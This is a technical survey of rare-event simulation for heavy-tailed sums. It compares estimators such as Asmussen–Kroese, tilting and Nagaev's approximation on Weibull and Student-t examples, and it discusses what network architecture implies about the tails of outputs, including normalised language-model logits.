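Asmussen and Kroese repeated their geometric-sum experiment with Weibull terms, although their theorem covers only sums with a fixed number of terms. The table shows their results for ρ = 0.75, where a nonempty sum has four terms on average. They measured the errors as in their Pareto tests, again after 10 million samples. The column headings are the probabilities given by the single big jump approximation.

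| β | Method | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Asmussen–Kroese | 0.071% | 0.056% | 0.054% | 0.054% |
| 0.25 | Delayed hazard rate twisting | 0.331% | 0.588% | 0.795% | 0.963% |
| 0.5 | Asmussen–Kroese | 0.153% | 0.665% | 0.597% | 0.118% |
| 0.5 | Delayed hazard rate twisting | 0.315% | 3.820% | 1.101% | 1.068% |
| 0.75 | Asmussen–Kroese | 0.141% | 0.713% | 5.239% | 43.958% |
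| 0.75 | Delayed hazard rate twisting | 0.189% | 1.326% | 12.860% | 70.867% |

At β = 0.25 the results look like those for Pareto terms. At β = 0.5, which is inside the efficient range, the error rises more than fourfold before it falls again, presumably because several moderately large terms still contribute at intermediate probabilities. At β = 0.75 the error keeps rising. Hazard rate twisting does no better there, so the difficulty isn't specific to conditional Monte Carlo.

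The large errors are unreliable. The conditional estimator cannot have a larger variance than the importance sampler that changes the distribution of only one term. Yet at β = 0.75, ρ = 0.5 and a probability of 10⁻¹¹, the reported errors are 13.2% for the conditional estimator and 7.4% for the importance sampler. Stratifying the number of terms cannot increase the variance either, but the conditional estimator's reported error rises from 13.2% to 20.1% with stratification. Ten million samples were evidently too few to measure these variances.

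For a random sum of Weibull terms with β = 0.75 and about seven terms on average, an improved Asmussen–Kroese estimator gave a probability of 5.23 × 10⁻⁴ with a stated relative error of 0.4%. *Semiparametric Cross Entropy for rare-event simulation* (2013) reports 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ with an error of 0.03% for the same problem, and confirms it with a billion plain Monte Carlo samples. The earlier estimate was 2.8% too low, seven times its stated error.

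The method behind the newer figure separates outcomes in which a single term exceeds the threshold from those in which only the sum of several terms does. For the second group, it truncates every term at the threshold and samples from the ideal zero-variance distribution with a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one variable at a time. It then uses those draws to build an importance sampler.

### The improved algorithms stop at the same exponent

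Asmussen and Kortschak derive the exact error rate of the original estimator for Weibull terms and improve on it, but only for β < 0.585. In that range, the variance follows the same formula as for Pareto terms with finite variance, so the relative error falls like u^(β−1). With the correction described above for Pareto terms, the relative error falls like u^(2β−2), and they show that the coefficient n f(u) in that correction is asymptotically the best possible. *Error rates and improved algorithms for rare event simulation with heavy Weibull tails* (Kortschak and Asmussen, 2015) gives the full treatment.

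The correction does not fix the estimator above the critical exponent, because it cancels the fluctuation caused by ordinary values of the sampled terms, while the damaging contribution comes from values near u/2.

Even below the critical exponent, that contribution can dominate at practical probabilities. For two terms at F̄(u) = 10⁻⁸, numerical integration shows that the correction reduces the single-sample relative error from 1.3% to 0.8% at β = 0.25, but only from 43% to 38% at β = 0.5. The relative error vanishes in the limit, but at β = 0.5 the uncorrected 43% is still more than three times the 12% predicted by the asymptotic variance formula.

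### Beyond β = 1

In the 2017 paper on light-tailed sums, Asmussen and colleagues give the leading behaviour of the probability for β > 1, where the terms share a large sum almost equally. For the pure Weibull tail it simplifies to

P(S_n > u) ∼ n^(−1/2) (2πβ/(β − 1))^((n−1)/2) (u/n)^(β(n−1)/2) exp(−n(u/n)^β).

For two terms with β = 2, the formula gives √(π/2) u exp(−u²/2), which is 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ at u = 6.40. It is practically exact in this case because the omitted part is of order exp(−u²).

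They also prove simple bounds that hold at every u. Each X_i^β is a standard exponential variable, so the sum of all n has a gamma distribution. Since S_n^β is at most n^(β−1) times this sum, P(S_n > u) is at most the probability that the gamma variable exceeds n(u/n)^β. In the example, this upper bound is 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. The corresponding lower bound, about 10⁻¹⁶, is useless as a reference value.

Tilting is now possible, and it is guaranteed to be logarithmically efficient, as described at the start. To draw from the tilted density, Asmussen and colleagues use rejection sampling with a gamma proposal. A Gaussian proposal would have too light a tail for β between 1 and 2, even though the tilted density is close to Gaussian.

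For light-tailed terms, conditional estimators still help, but less than tilting does. Asmussen shows that conditioning on all terms but the last reduces the variance by a factor that grows with the threshold u, whereas for subexponential terms it removes only a fraction 1/n of the variance. For two exponential terms, the ratio of the conditional estimator's variance to that of plain sampling tends to zero like 2/u.

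For β > 1 we can express each estimator's performance by the power q for which E[Z²] behaves like p^q, where plain sampling has q = 1 and logarithmic efficiency means q = 2. From the 2017 paper, holding back the last term has

q = (na/(1 + (n − 1)a))^(β−1), with a = 2^(1/(β−1)).

For β = 2 this is 4/3 with two terms and only 1.05 with ten. The Asmussen–Kroese estimator with two terms reaches 3/2 for every β above 1. As in the calculation of the critical exponent, the second moment contains exp(−3(u/2)^β), but p now behaves like exp(−2(u/2)^β), which gives 3/2. With n terms, q is at most 1 + 1/n because of outcomes in which all terms contribute equally to the total, so the limit for ten terms is 1.1.

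The table shows the two-term problem on both sides of the border between heavy and light tails. In the first three rows, u is chosen so that F̄(u) = 10⁻⁸, and in the last two, so that the true probability is 10⁻⁸. Plain sampling has a relative error between 5,000 and 10,000 in every row.

| β | u | True probability | Holding back the last term | Asmussen–Kroese | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
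| 0.25 | 115,000 | 2.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,000 | 0.013 | does not exist |
| 0.5 | 339 | 2.14 × 10⁻⁸ | 4,700 | 0.43 | does not exist |
| 0.75 | 48.6 | 3.61 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 | 4.9 | does not exist |
| 1 | 21.5 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 | 22 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 6.40 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 340 | 46 | 2.6 |

The Asmussen–Kroese error changes smoothly through β = 1, although the formal class changes there. What changes abruptly is the availability of tilting.

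With more terms, tilting has a clear advantage even at moderate probabilities. Asmussen compared the methods on a sum of ten gamma variables, each distributed like the sum of three standard exponentials. At the threshold that the sum exceeds with probability 1%, conditioning by holding back the last term leaves 56% of the variance of plain sampling, tilting leaves 3.2%, and using both leaves 1.0%. He concludes that conditioning alone is hardly worthwhile for light tails, except possibly with very few terms.

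### Revealing which tail an estimator assumes

A useful test set keeps the number of terms and the approximate probability fixed and varies β. Values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 2 cover the different behaviours.

An estimator that counts only single big jumps passes at β = 0.25, but it misses 6% of the probability at β = 0.5 and nearly half at β = 0.75. At β = 2 it returns about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻⁸. An estimator that assumes all terms rise together does well at β = 2 but misses nearly all of the probability at β = 0.25. Running each case at several probabilities helps, because at β = 0.5 an error can grow as the probability falls from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ and then shrink. Some cases should have three or more terms, because two-term sums cannot show three terms sharing a large total, which matters most at β = 0.75.

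The light-tailed cases should include distributions other than the Gaussian. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the two-term sum at β = 2 gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹³ at u = 6.40, about 13,000 times too small. Tilting is accurate on this sum, so failure on it indicates that an estimator assumes a Gaussian shape, not just a light tail.

One test case should sum terms with different exponents. Asmussen and colleagues show that when the sum of two such light-tailed terms is large, the terms split it so that their hazard rates are equal. With exponents 3 and 2 and u = 5, where the probability is about 10⁻⁶, the first term supplies about 1.5 and the second about 3.5. As u grows, the first term's contribution increases only like √u, so the second term eventually supplies nearly all of the sum. An estimator that classifies a tail as heavy whenever one term dominates would wrongly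 classify this one as heavy.

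## Sums of many Student-t variables: Gaussian at first, one large term later

The sums in the earlier sections mostly had between two and ten terms. When a sum has hundreds of terms with finite variance, the central limit theorem also applies, so the tail can look Gaussian down to quite small probabilities and follow a power law only at smaller ones. Knowing the tail class of the terms is then not enough to predict how the sum behaves at a given probability.

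A Student-t variable with ν degrees of freedom resembles a Gaussian near its centre, but its tail probability falls like x^(−ν), so it is regularly varying with index α = ν. For ν > 2 it has variance ν/(ν − 2). Sums of many such variables arise, for example, when a logit adds up hundreds of activation coordinates and the prior on activations makes those coordinates independent Student-t variables.

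### Nagaev's approximation

Suppose the terms have mean zero, variance σ² and a regularly varying right tail F̄(x) = L(x)/x^α with α > 2. Suppose also that E[|X|^(2+δ)] is finite for some δ > 0, which mainly restricts the left tail, since α > 2 already takes care of the right one. Nagaev's theorem, as Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, state it, then gives for x ≥ √n

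P(S_n > x) = (1 + o(1)) P(G > x/(σ√n)) + (1 + o(1)) n F̄(x),

where G is standard Gaussian and the o(1) terms vanish as n grows. The first part covers outcomes in which all the terms lean slightly upwards, and the second covers a single big jump.

To find where the two parts cross, compare their sizes for x a little above √n. The Gaussian part is roughly exp(−x²/(2σ²n)), and the jump part is roughly n^(1−α/2). Setting them equal gives

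x ≈ σ√((α − 2) n log n).

Mikosch and Yslas (2019), in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*, give the same boundary for terms with variance 1. For any constant smaller than α − 2, the Gaussian part alone is accurate at every threshold from √n up to the resulting boundary. Above a boundary with a larger constant, n F̄(x) alone is accurate at every threshold.

For α < 2 there is no Gaussian range. Berger and colleagues show that a sum far above its usual scale always gets there through one large term, which is why the Lévy sum showed no crossover.

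For sums of other subexponential terms, there can be a wide gap between the Gaussian range and the single-jump range, where neither approximation holds. For Weibull terms with β = 1/2 and variance 1, Mikosch and Yslas put the end of the Gaussian range near n^(2/3) and the start of the single-jump range near n. With 512 terms, and ignoring constants, those are about 3 and 23 standard deviations of the sum.

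### 512 terms with five degrees of freedom

The sum of 512 independent Student-t variables with ν = 5, divided by √512, has variance 5/3 and standard deviation 1.29. For a single term to push this scaled sum above s, the term must exceed s√512 = 22.6s, which has probability close to 9.49/(22.6s)⁵. Any of the 512 terms could do this, so the jump part of the tail is 512 times that probability, or about 8.19 × 10⁻⁴/s⁵.

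The last column gives the true probability, computed from the characteristic function of a single Student-t variable. For ν = 5, this function is exp(−√5|t|)(1 + √5|t| + 5t²/3). We replace t by t/√512, take the 512th power and invert the result numerically.

| Threshold s | Gaussian part | Jump part | Sum of the two | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.38 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.62 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
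| 6 | 1.68 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.78 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 2.94 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.87 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.82 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 2.88 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.50 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.53 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

At s = 5 the Gaussian part is 200 times the jump part, and at s = 8 it is about 90 times smaller than the jump part. The two parts are equal at s = 6.86, where the true probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, well inside the range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹.

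The simple boundary formula puts the crossover at 5.58, which is too low because the Gaussian part is still fifty times as large as the one-large-term part at that threshold. A sharper formula from Berger and colleagues, which includes the slowly varying factor and a log log n term, puts it at about 6.7.

The two-part approximation is too low near the crossover, by almost half at s = 7. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) gives two conditions for n F̄(x) to be accurate, and these account for the gap. First, many small steps must be an unlikely way to reach x. For terms with variance 1, the paper suggests as a heuristic that this begins where x² = −2n log(n F̄(x)), which corresponds to s = 7.6 here. Second, F̄ must hardly change when its argument shifts by the typical size of the whole sum. For regularly varying terms, the second condition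 is the weaker one in the limit, but it still fails at n = 512. If the other 511 terms add one standard deviation, the large term needs to supply only 5.7 of the 7, which is 2.8 times as likely as supplying all 7.

### A Gaussian fit that passes its check

A Gaussian with the same variance as this sum gives a probability of 10⁻⁴ for exceeding the threshold 4.80. The true probability is about 9% higher. A million plain samples would not reveal the difference, because they would contain about 109 hits, give or take 10, compared with the 100 expected under the Gaussian.

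Under the fitted Gaussian, the probability of exceeding 8.21 is 10⁻¹⁰. The true probability is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 350 times larger. The error is far greater farther into the tail. The sum exceeds a threshold of about 24 with probability 10⁻¹⁰, but the Gaussian probability there is about 10⁻⁷⁹.

The point where the fit fails depends on more than the tail index. The next table gives the point where the two parts are equal, in standard deviations of the sum.

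| Degrees of freedom | Terms | Crossover | Size of each part there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 3.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 512 | 5.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 8,192 | 6.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 512 | 8.3 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Student-t variables with ten degrees of freedom are formally heavy-tailed, but a Gaussian describes a sum of 512 of them at any probability one could want to estimate. With five degrees of freedom, a Gaussian may or may not describe the sum at a probability of 10⁻⁷, depending on whether there are 32 terms or 8,192. For n terms with α degrees of freedom, the probability at which one large term takes over from the Gaussian falls like n^(1−α/2), apart from logarithmic factors, which is n^(−3/2) for α = 5.

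Uneven weights have the same effect as reducing the number of terms. If the sum is Σ w_i X_i with Σ w_i² = 1, the variance does not depend on how the weights are spread, but the jump part is proportional to Σ |w_i|^α. If one of the 512 terms carries 10% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, then for α = 5 the jump part is nearly forty times larger than with equal weights, about what it would be for 46 equally weighted terms. Under the same two-part approximation, the crossover is then at about 4.4 standard deviations, where each part is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the crossover probability with equal weights.

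### Tilting with a cap

A Student-t variable has no finite exponential moments, so tilting again needs a cap on the terms. In the Gaussian range, a tilt of about θ = 0.6s brings the mean of the sum, after division by √512, up to s. This tilt fails badly if the terms are capped at the threshold itself. At s = 6, the factor exp(θx) reaches exp(21.6), or 2.4 billion, at the cap. This more than offsets the rarity of such values, so about 70 of the 512 terms in each sample would land near the cap.

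A much lower cap prevents this. Berger and colleagues split the event in their proofs by whether the largest term exceeds roughly σ²n/x. In the example, this cap is 6.3 on the scale of a single Student-t variable, compared with 136 for the threshold. Below such a cap, the tilt behaves as it does for light tails. But almost a third of ordinary samples contain a term above 6.3, so a simulation that used this cap would need another method for a large share of the event.

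Murthy and colleagues keep the cap at the threshold and weaken the tilt instead, to θ = −log(n F̄(x))/x. At s = 6 this gives 2.7 instead of 3.6. They add a separate forced-jump estimate, as described for Lévy sums, for outcomes with a term above the threshold, so the total is unbiased on both sides of the crossover. They call the part with no term above the threshold residual because it becomes negligible in their limit, but here it makes up 97% of the probability at s = 6, about three quarters at 7 and half at 8.

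Their efficiency proof covers thresholds above n^(1/2+ε) for a fixed ε > 0, which excludes thresholds near √(n log n), where the crossover lies. According to Hult and Svensson, Blanchet and Liu's mixture sampler has a similar restriction. The proof of Murthy and colleagues requires the n-th power of the normalising constant to stay bounded, and at s = 6 it is already about 700. The method still works on this example. A rough calculation gives a single-sample relative error between 3 and 6 at all four thresholds in the first table, so a few thousand samples are enough for 10% accuracy.

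### The Asmussen–Kroese estimator

This estimator samples 511 terms and returns Z = n F̄(max(M_(n−1), u − S_(n−1))), where u is the threshold for the undivided sum. We can assess its performance with many terms by using the symmetry identity again, which implies that E[Z²] equals p times the average of Z over outcomes in which the sum exceeds u and the held-back term is the largest.

On the single-jump side, that average is mostly tiny because u − S_(n−1) is large. On the Gaussian side, the sampled terms already sum to nearly u, so the held-back term only has to be the largest. Then Z, which is n F̄ evaluated at the second-largest of all the terms, is typically around 1. So E[Z²] is about as large as p, as under plain sampling, and holding back one term gives no improvement.

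This is hard to see in a short run. At s = 6, most of the probability comes from samples in which the sum of the 511 terms alone, divided by √512, exceeds 5.5. That happens only about once in 100,000 samples, so a run of 10,000 will rarely include one. A run of that length typically gives an estimate of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which mainly reflects the single-jump outcomes. This is roughly a sixth of the true probability, and the error bar is far too small to cover the gap. At s = 8, a run of the same length usually comes within a few percent of the true value, because outcomes in which all the terms share the excess now make up only about 1% of the probability. Those outcomes still dominate the variance, so the theoretical relative error of one sample is several hundred, even though nearly every run of realistic length is accurate.

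### What a tail-index estimate can settle

The usual way to estimate α from data is the Hill estimator. It takes the k largest of N draws, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the (k+1)-th largest, and returns the reciprocal of that average. This works well for an exact power law, but for other distributions it measures how steep the tail is around the k-th largest draw, and the slope may be different further out.

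In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron simulated 10,000 draws from a symmetric stable distribution with α = 1.8. Plotted against k, the Hill estimates level off at about 2.85 for k between 200 and 400, and practitioners are told to read the tail index from this flat region. The estimates come close to 1.8 only for k below 50. This error changes the conclusion, because an index of 2.85 would imply a finite variance and a crossover, while the true distribution has infinite variance and its sums have no Gaussian range. The estimates improve slowly with more data when α is close to 2. For α = 1.95, a straight-line fit to the tail on logarithmic axes still gave 2.02 with 100 million draws.

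Samples of the 512-term sum also make its tail look too light. Its true tail index is 5, the same as that of its terms, but the slope of the true probabilities on logarithmic axes is about 18 between s = 5 and s = 7, and about 9 between 7 and 8. A million draws usually reach only a little beyond 6, so even a perfect measurement of the slope within the sample would greatly overestimate the tail index.

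Estimating the tail index from the individual terms avoids this error, because the index of 5 is visible in them much earlier in the tail. But it doesn't show whether the power law continues. If the Student-t terms could never exceed 100, only about one draw in a billion would change, and a sample of a million terms would almost certainly look the same. Yet the probability that the sum exceeds 8 would fall from 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ to roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹, because the large term that usually causes the event has to be well above 100.

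## Random networks: what the architecture allows in the tail

Some limits on how heavy a network's tail can be follow from its architecture, without any training or measurement. However, "the tail of a network" can refer to at least five different distributions, and a heavy tail in one implies little about the others.

### Five different tails

| What varies | What stays fixed | What a heavy tail means |
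|---|---|---|
| Input | Weights | A logit or margin is occasionally far above its usual value |
| Coordinate of the activation | Weights and input | A few coordinates are far larger than the rest |
| Token in the vocabulary | Weights and input | A few tokens have logits far above the others |
| Weights | Input | A few randomly drawn networks give a very large value |
| Sampled completion | Weights and prompt | Some score of the generated text is occasionally extreme |

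A fixed model outputs a rare target token when its margin is positive, and how often that happens depends only on the tail over inputs. If one activation coordinate is close to 1,000 for every input while the others are around 1, the tail over coordinates is extreme. But the large coordinate contributes nearly the same amount to a logit for every input, so it does not explain why an output is rare.

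If the model draws its tokens at random, even a single prompt can produce rare events. At the standard sampling temperature, a token whose logit is 20 below the largest has a probability of at most exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) studies events of this kind in a model's sampled text. Ideally, the sampler would be guided by the probability that the event will occur given the text so far, but before the first token this is the probability to be estimated. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a weighted population of partial texts and proves that the estimation errors become Gaussian as the population grows.

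### Functions with bounded slope

The case for light tails over inputs rests on how fast an output can change. A function g is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes g by more than Lr. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, any such function satisfies

P(g − E[g] > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)),

however many inputs there are. A ReLU network alternates matrix multiplications with the function max(z, 0), whose slope is at most 1. Each of its outputs is therefore Lipschitz, with L at most the product of the largest factors by which the matrices can stretch a vector. It follows that a fixed ReLU network with Gaussian inputs is light-tailed.

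*On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (Tam and Dunson, 2025) proves this for every finite feed-forward network with Lipschitz activation functions, and shows that more training data or a larger network cannot change it. Inputs with any log-concave density, such as the exponential, still give an output tail that falls at least exponentially fast. The paper extends the Gaussian result to diffusion models, which generate data by repeatedly applying a network to noise. Tam and Dunson also trained a four-layer generator with 64 Gaussian inputs on 10,000 draws from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. The generated samples matched the centre of the distribution well but contained no outliers. *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (2023) proves a similar limitation for standard variational autoencoders with piecewise-linear decoders.

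Normalising flows are generative models that transform a simple random vector by an invertible map. An earlier paper on them, *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019), proves that a Lipschitz map cannot turn a light-tailed distribution into a heavy-tailed one. In one dimension, if an increasing map T has slope at most M, then T(z) ≤ T(0) + Mz for z > 0, so E[exp(λT(Z))] is finite whenever E[exp(λMZ)] is. If Z is light-tailed, the second expectation is finite for small enough λ > 0, so T(Z) is light-tailed too. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) refines the theorem to cover how fast the tail falls as well as its class.

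Jaini and colleagues tested the effect by training a flow to turn a two-dimensional Gaussian into a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom. They measured the tails with a coefficient for how steeply the quantiles grow, which was 0.15 for the Gaussian, 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for the trained flow. The coefficient's limiting values are 0 for the Gaussian and 0.5 for the target, so the measurements describe the observed range, not the extreme tail. The average log-likelihood of the test data differed by only 0.13 between the target and the trained flow, so this usual measure of fit barely reflected the missing tail. When the flow started from a Student-t distribution with adjustable degrees of freedom instead, its coefficient rose to 0.80.

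### How little the bound guarantees at 10⁻⁸

The Lipschitz bound is very loose for ordinary networks. One example is a wide ReLU network with four hidden layers, n units per layer and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n, a common initialisation. Each square weight matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 2.83, so the bound on L for one output is about 90, but the slope near a typical input is only about 1.4. The inequality guarantees a probability below 10⁻⁸ only beyond t = 549, more than 380 standard deviations of the output.

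A light-tailed network can also be indistinguishable from a heavy-tailed variable over the whole range of interest. Let g(z) be exp(z) up to z = 6 and a straight line with the same slope, about 403, beyond that. A ReLU network with one input can approximate this function as closely as we like. With a Gaussian input, the output is practically lognormal down to a probability of 10⁻⁹ and has a Gaussian tail only beyond that. It exceeds 274 with probability 10⁻⁸, whereas a Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 13.8 with that probability.

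Exponential tilting handles this example easily if we tilt the input rather than the output. The event g > 274 is the event z > 5.61, and shifting the input's mean to 5.61 gives a single-sample relative error of about 2.5, the same as for the Gaussian sum at the start. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) generalize this to ReLU networks and several other predictors. They use mixed-integer programming to find the most probable inputs in the event, sample around those points, and prove efficiency guarantees. The method does not apply directly to language models, because their input is a sequence of tokens, which has no mean to shift.

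### Normalised logits are bounded

Language models have a stronger limit than a bounded slope. Nearly all of them rescale the final activation before computing logits. The most common rule, the root-mean-square norm, divides a vector x with d coordinates by √(ε + the mean of its squared coordinates), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The rescaled vector is never longer than √d. Multiplying it by a learned gain γ and adding a learned bias b gives the final vector, whose product with the token's weight vector w is the logit. Hence

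|logit| ≤ √d |γ⊙w| + |b·w|,

where ⊙ denotes coordinatewise multiplication. The margin, a difference between two logits, is bounded too.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this geometry to identify models. If we ignore ε, the normalised vectors lie on a sphere, so the logits lie on a stretched and rotated sphere, an ellipsoid that differs from model to model. With ε, the logits lie just inside the ellipsoid. In tests on several open-weight models, each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipsoid than any other model's outputs were.

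Normalisation also discards the length of the activation. Doubling every coordinate leaves the normalised vector unchanged, apart from the effect of ε, so the same token wins. A multivariate Student-t vector centred at zero is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a heavy-tailed random number, so it gives every token the same probability of winning as the Gaussian vector does. The activations before normalisation, which Parulekar and Liu model, can therefore be heavy-tailed without making any rare output more likely. The winning token changes only if the activation's direction changes, for example because one coordinate grows while the others do not.

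If the direction does change, the bound may be too far out to matter. When 512 independent Student-t coordinates with five degrees of freedom are normalised, each has a standard deviation of about 1 and can never exceed √512, or 22.6. Yet each exceeds 6 with probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 250,000 times the Gaussian value, because normalisation hardly affects the power law at that level. To exceed 20 after normalisation, a coordinate must exceed 43 of its standard deviations beforehand, which is roughly 45 times less likely than exceeding 20 of them.

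The limit from finitely many inputs, mentioned at the start, is even less informative, because it gives no indication of where the bound lies.

### Products fatten tails

The Lipschitz argument fails when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, because the slope of a product grows with its factors. For independent standard Gaussian variables, E[exp(θG_1G_2)] = 1/√(1 − θ²) when |θ| < 1, so the product of two has an exponential tail, which is still light. With a third factor, the expectation of exp(θG_1G_2G_3) given G_3 is 1/√(1 − θ²G_3²) if |θG_3| < 1 and infinite otherwise. For every θ ≠ 0, there is a positive probability that |θG_3| ≥ 1, so the unconditional expectation is infinite and the product of three is heavy-tailed.

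The same pattern holds for more factors. To reach a product x, k factors are most likely to each have size x^(1/k), so on a logarithmic scale the tail behaves like exp(−(k/2)x^(2/k)), a Weibull tail with β = 2/k. For three factors β = 2/3, which is heavy but still above 0.585, the critical exponent at which the Asmussen–Kroese estimator loses logarithmic efficiency. All these products have variance 1, but the level exceeded with probability 10⁻⁸ is 5.6 for one factor, 16 for two and 36 for three.

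Modern networks contain many products. A gated layer applies an activation function to one linear function of its input and multiplies the result by another, so its output can grow quadratically. Two such layers in a row, without normalisation, can produce fourth-degree growth and a tail with β = 1/2 on Gaussian inputs. Attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different positions in the text, also computes its scores as products. But it then converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average of vectors from those positions and cannot be longer than the longest of them.

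In a typical transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer also normalises its input. This bounds all the factors and therefore their products. Multiplication can still fatten the tail at moderate probabilities, but when a layer adds many products, the centre of the resulting distribution may again look Gaussian, as in the Student-t sums.

Several flow designs multiply one coordinate by the exponential of a function of the others, which could in principle also produce a heavy tail from a Gaussian source. Jaini and colleagues found that training these flows on heavy-tailed data became unstable. Practical implementations bound the multiplier, which removes both the instability and the heavy tail. Flows built from higher-degree polynomials did learn the Student-t tail.

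### Tails over random weights

Theoretical papers on heavy-tailed networks often study another distribution, in which the input is fixed and the weights are random. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues, 2018) considers fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights and activation functions that, like ReLU, grow linearly in at least one direction. It proves that the tail of a unit in layer ℓ is, on a logarithmic scale, a Weibull tail with β = 2/ℓ. Units therefore have Gaussian tails in the first layer, exponential tails in the second and heavy tails from the third on. Bounded activation functions such as tanh are an exception because their outputs cannot become large.

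These exponents match those for products of Gaussians, because a signal passing through ℓ layers is multiplied by ℓ random weights. The proof works by induction on the moments. Each additional layer of random weights multiplies the k-th root of the k-th moment by a factor of order √k.

This result does not describe rare inputs, as a linear network with one unit per layer shows. Its output is w_3w_2w_1x. If x is fixed and the weights are drawn from Gaussians, the output is a constant times a product of three Gaussians, which is heavy-tailed. This tail describes how often a randomly initialised network gives a very large output on a given input. A deployed model has fixed weights, so the relevant tail is the one over random inputs, and in this example it is Gaussian when x is Gaussian.

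Later work describes the tail over random weights more precisely. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) illustrates how the tail grows in a 100-layer ReLU network whose layers narrow from 1,000 units to 10. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard, 2021) replaces the upper bounds with a more accurate description of the tail. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) expresses the output distribution through a family of special functions and finds that deeper networks have heavier tails at any width.

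Even when the weights are random, the formal tail class describes only part of the tail. As the width goes to infinity with suitably scaled weights, units at every fixed depth become Gaussian. A second-layer unit with 256 units below it has a formally exponential tail, but by direct calculation its probability of exceeding 5.61 standard deviations is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, only five times the Gaussian value of 10⁻⁸.

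Layer normalisation can change the tail, so the remark by Vladimirova and colleagues that normalisation does not influence it cannot be right in general. If a normalisation with no gain or bias precedes a layer of Gaussian weights, the vector entering that layer has length at most √d, whatever the earlier layers do. The tail of each unit in that layer, taken over the random weights, is then no heavier than a Gaussian's at any depth.

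### Estimating a random network's outputs without sampling

Random weights can also help with the question about inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of one network with randomly drawn weights over Gaussian inputs. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network of the kind described above. Their algorithm computes an approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input.

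The approximation consists of cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above measure departures from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K:

1. It starts with the Gaussian input, whose means are zero and whose covariance matrix is the identity.
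2. At each matrix multiplication, it transforms the cumulants by an exact linear rule.
3. At each activation function, it expands the function in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian variables, and uses the leading terms to compute the new cumulants.
4. At the output, it returns the estimated means.

For example, suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1 before a ReLU, and K = 2. After the ReLU, the algorithm gives each a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and divides their covariance by four. It computes the means and variances from exact one-dimensional integrals but keeps only the first term of the series for the covariance. One term is accurate enough because covariances between different neurons are small in a wide network. Variances are not small, and when Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment of repeated neurons and one related correction, the error no longer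 fell as width increased.

For polynomial activation functions and a fixed depth, the mean squared error provably falls like n^(−K), where n is the width. If the required error is small enough, a faster version of the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and equal computation, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, they did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time is generally smaller because part of the code is inefficient.

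To test rare-event estimation, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of exceeding 3. The networks had width 256, with three ReLU layers followed by this threshold layer. The probabilities varied between neurons because each neuron has its own mean and variance. With K = 3, their method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. At probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, its relative error (root mean squared error divided by root mean squared probability) was below 30%, whereas plain sampling with that many samples would have an error of about 1,000%. The method outperformed every baseline down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. At small enough probabilities, no method was significantly better than always estimating zero.

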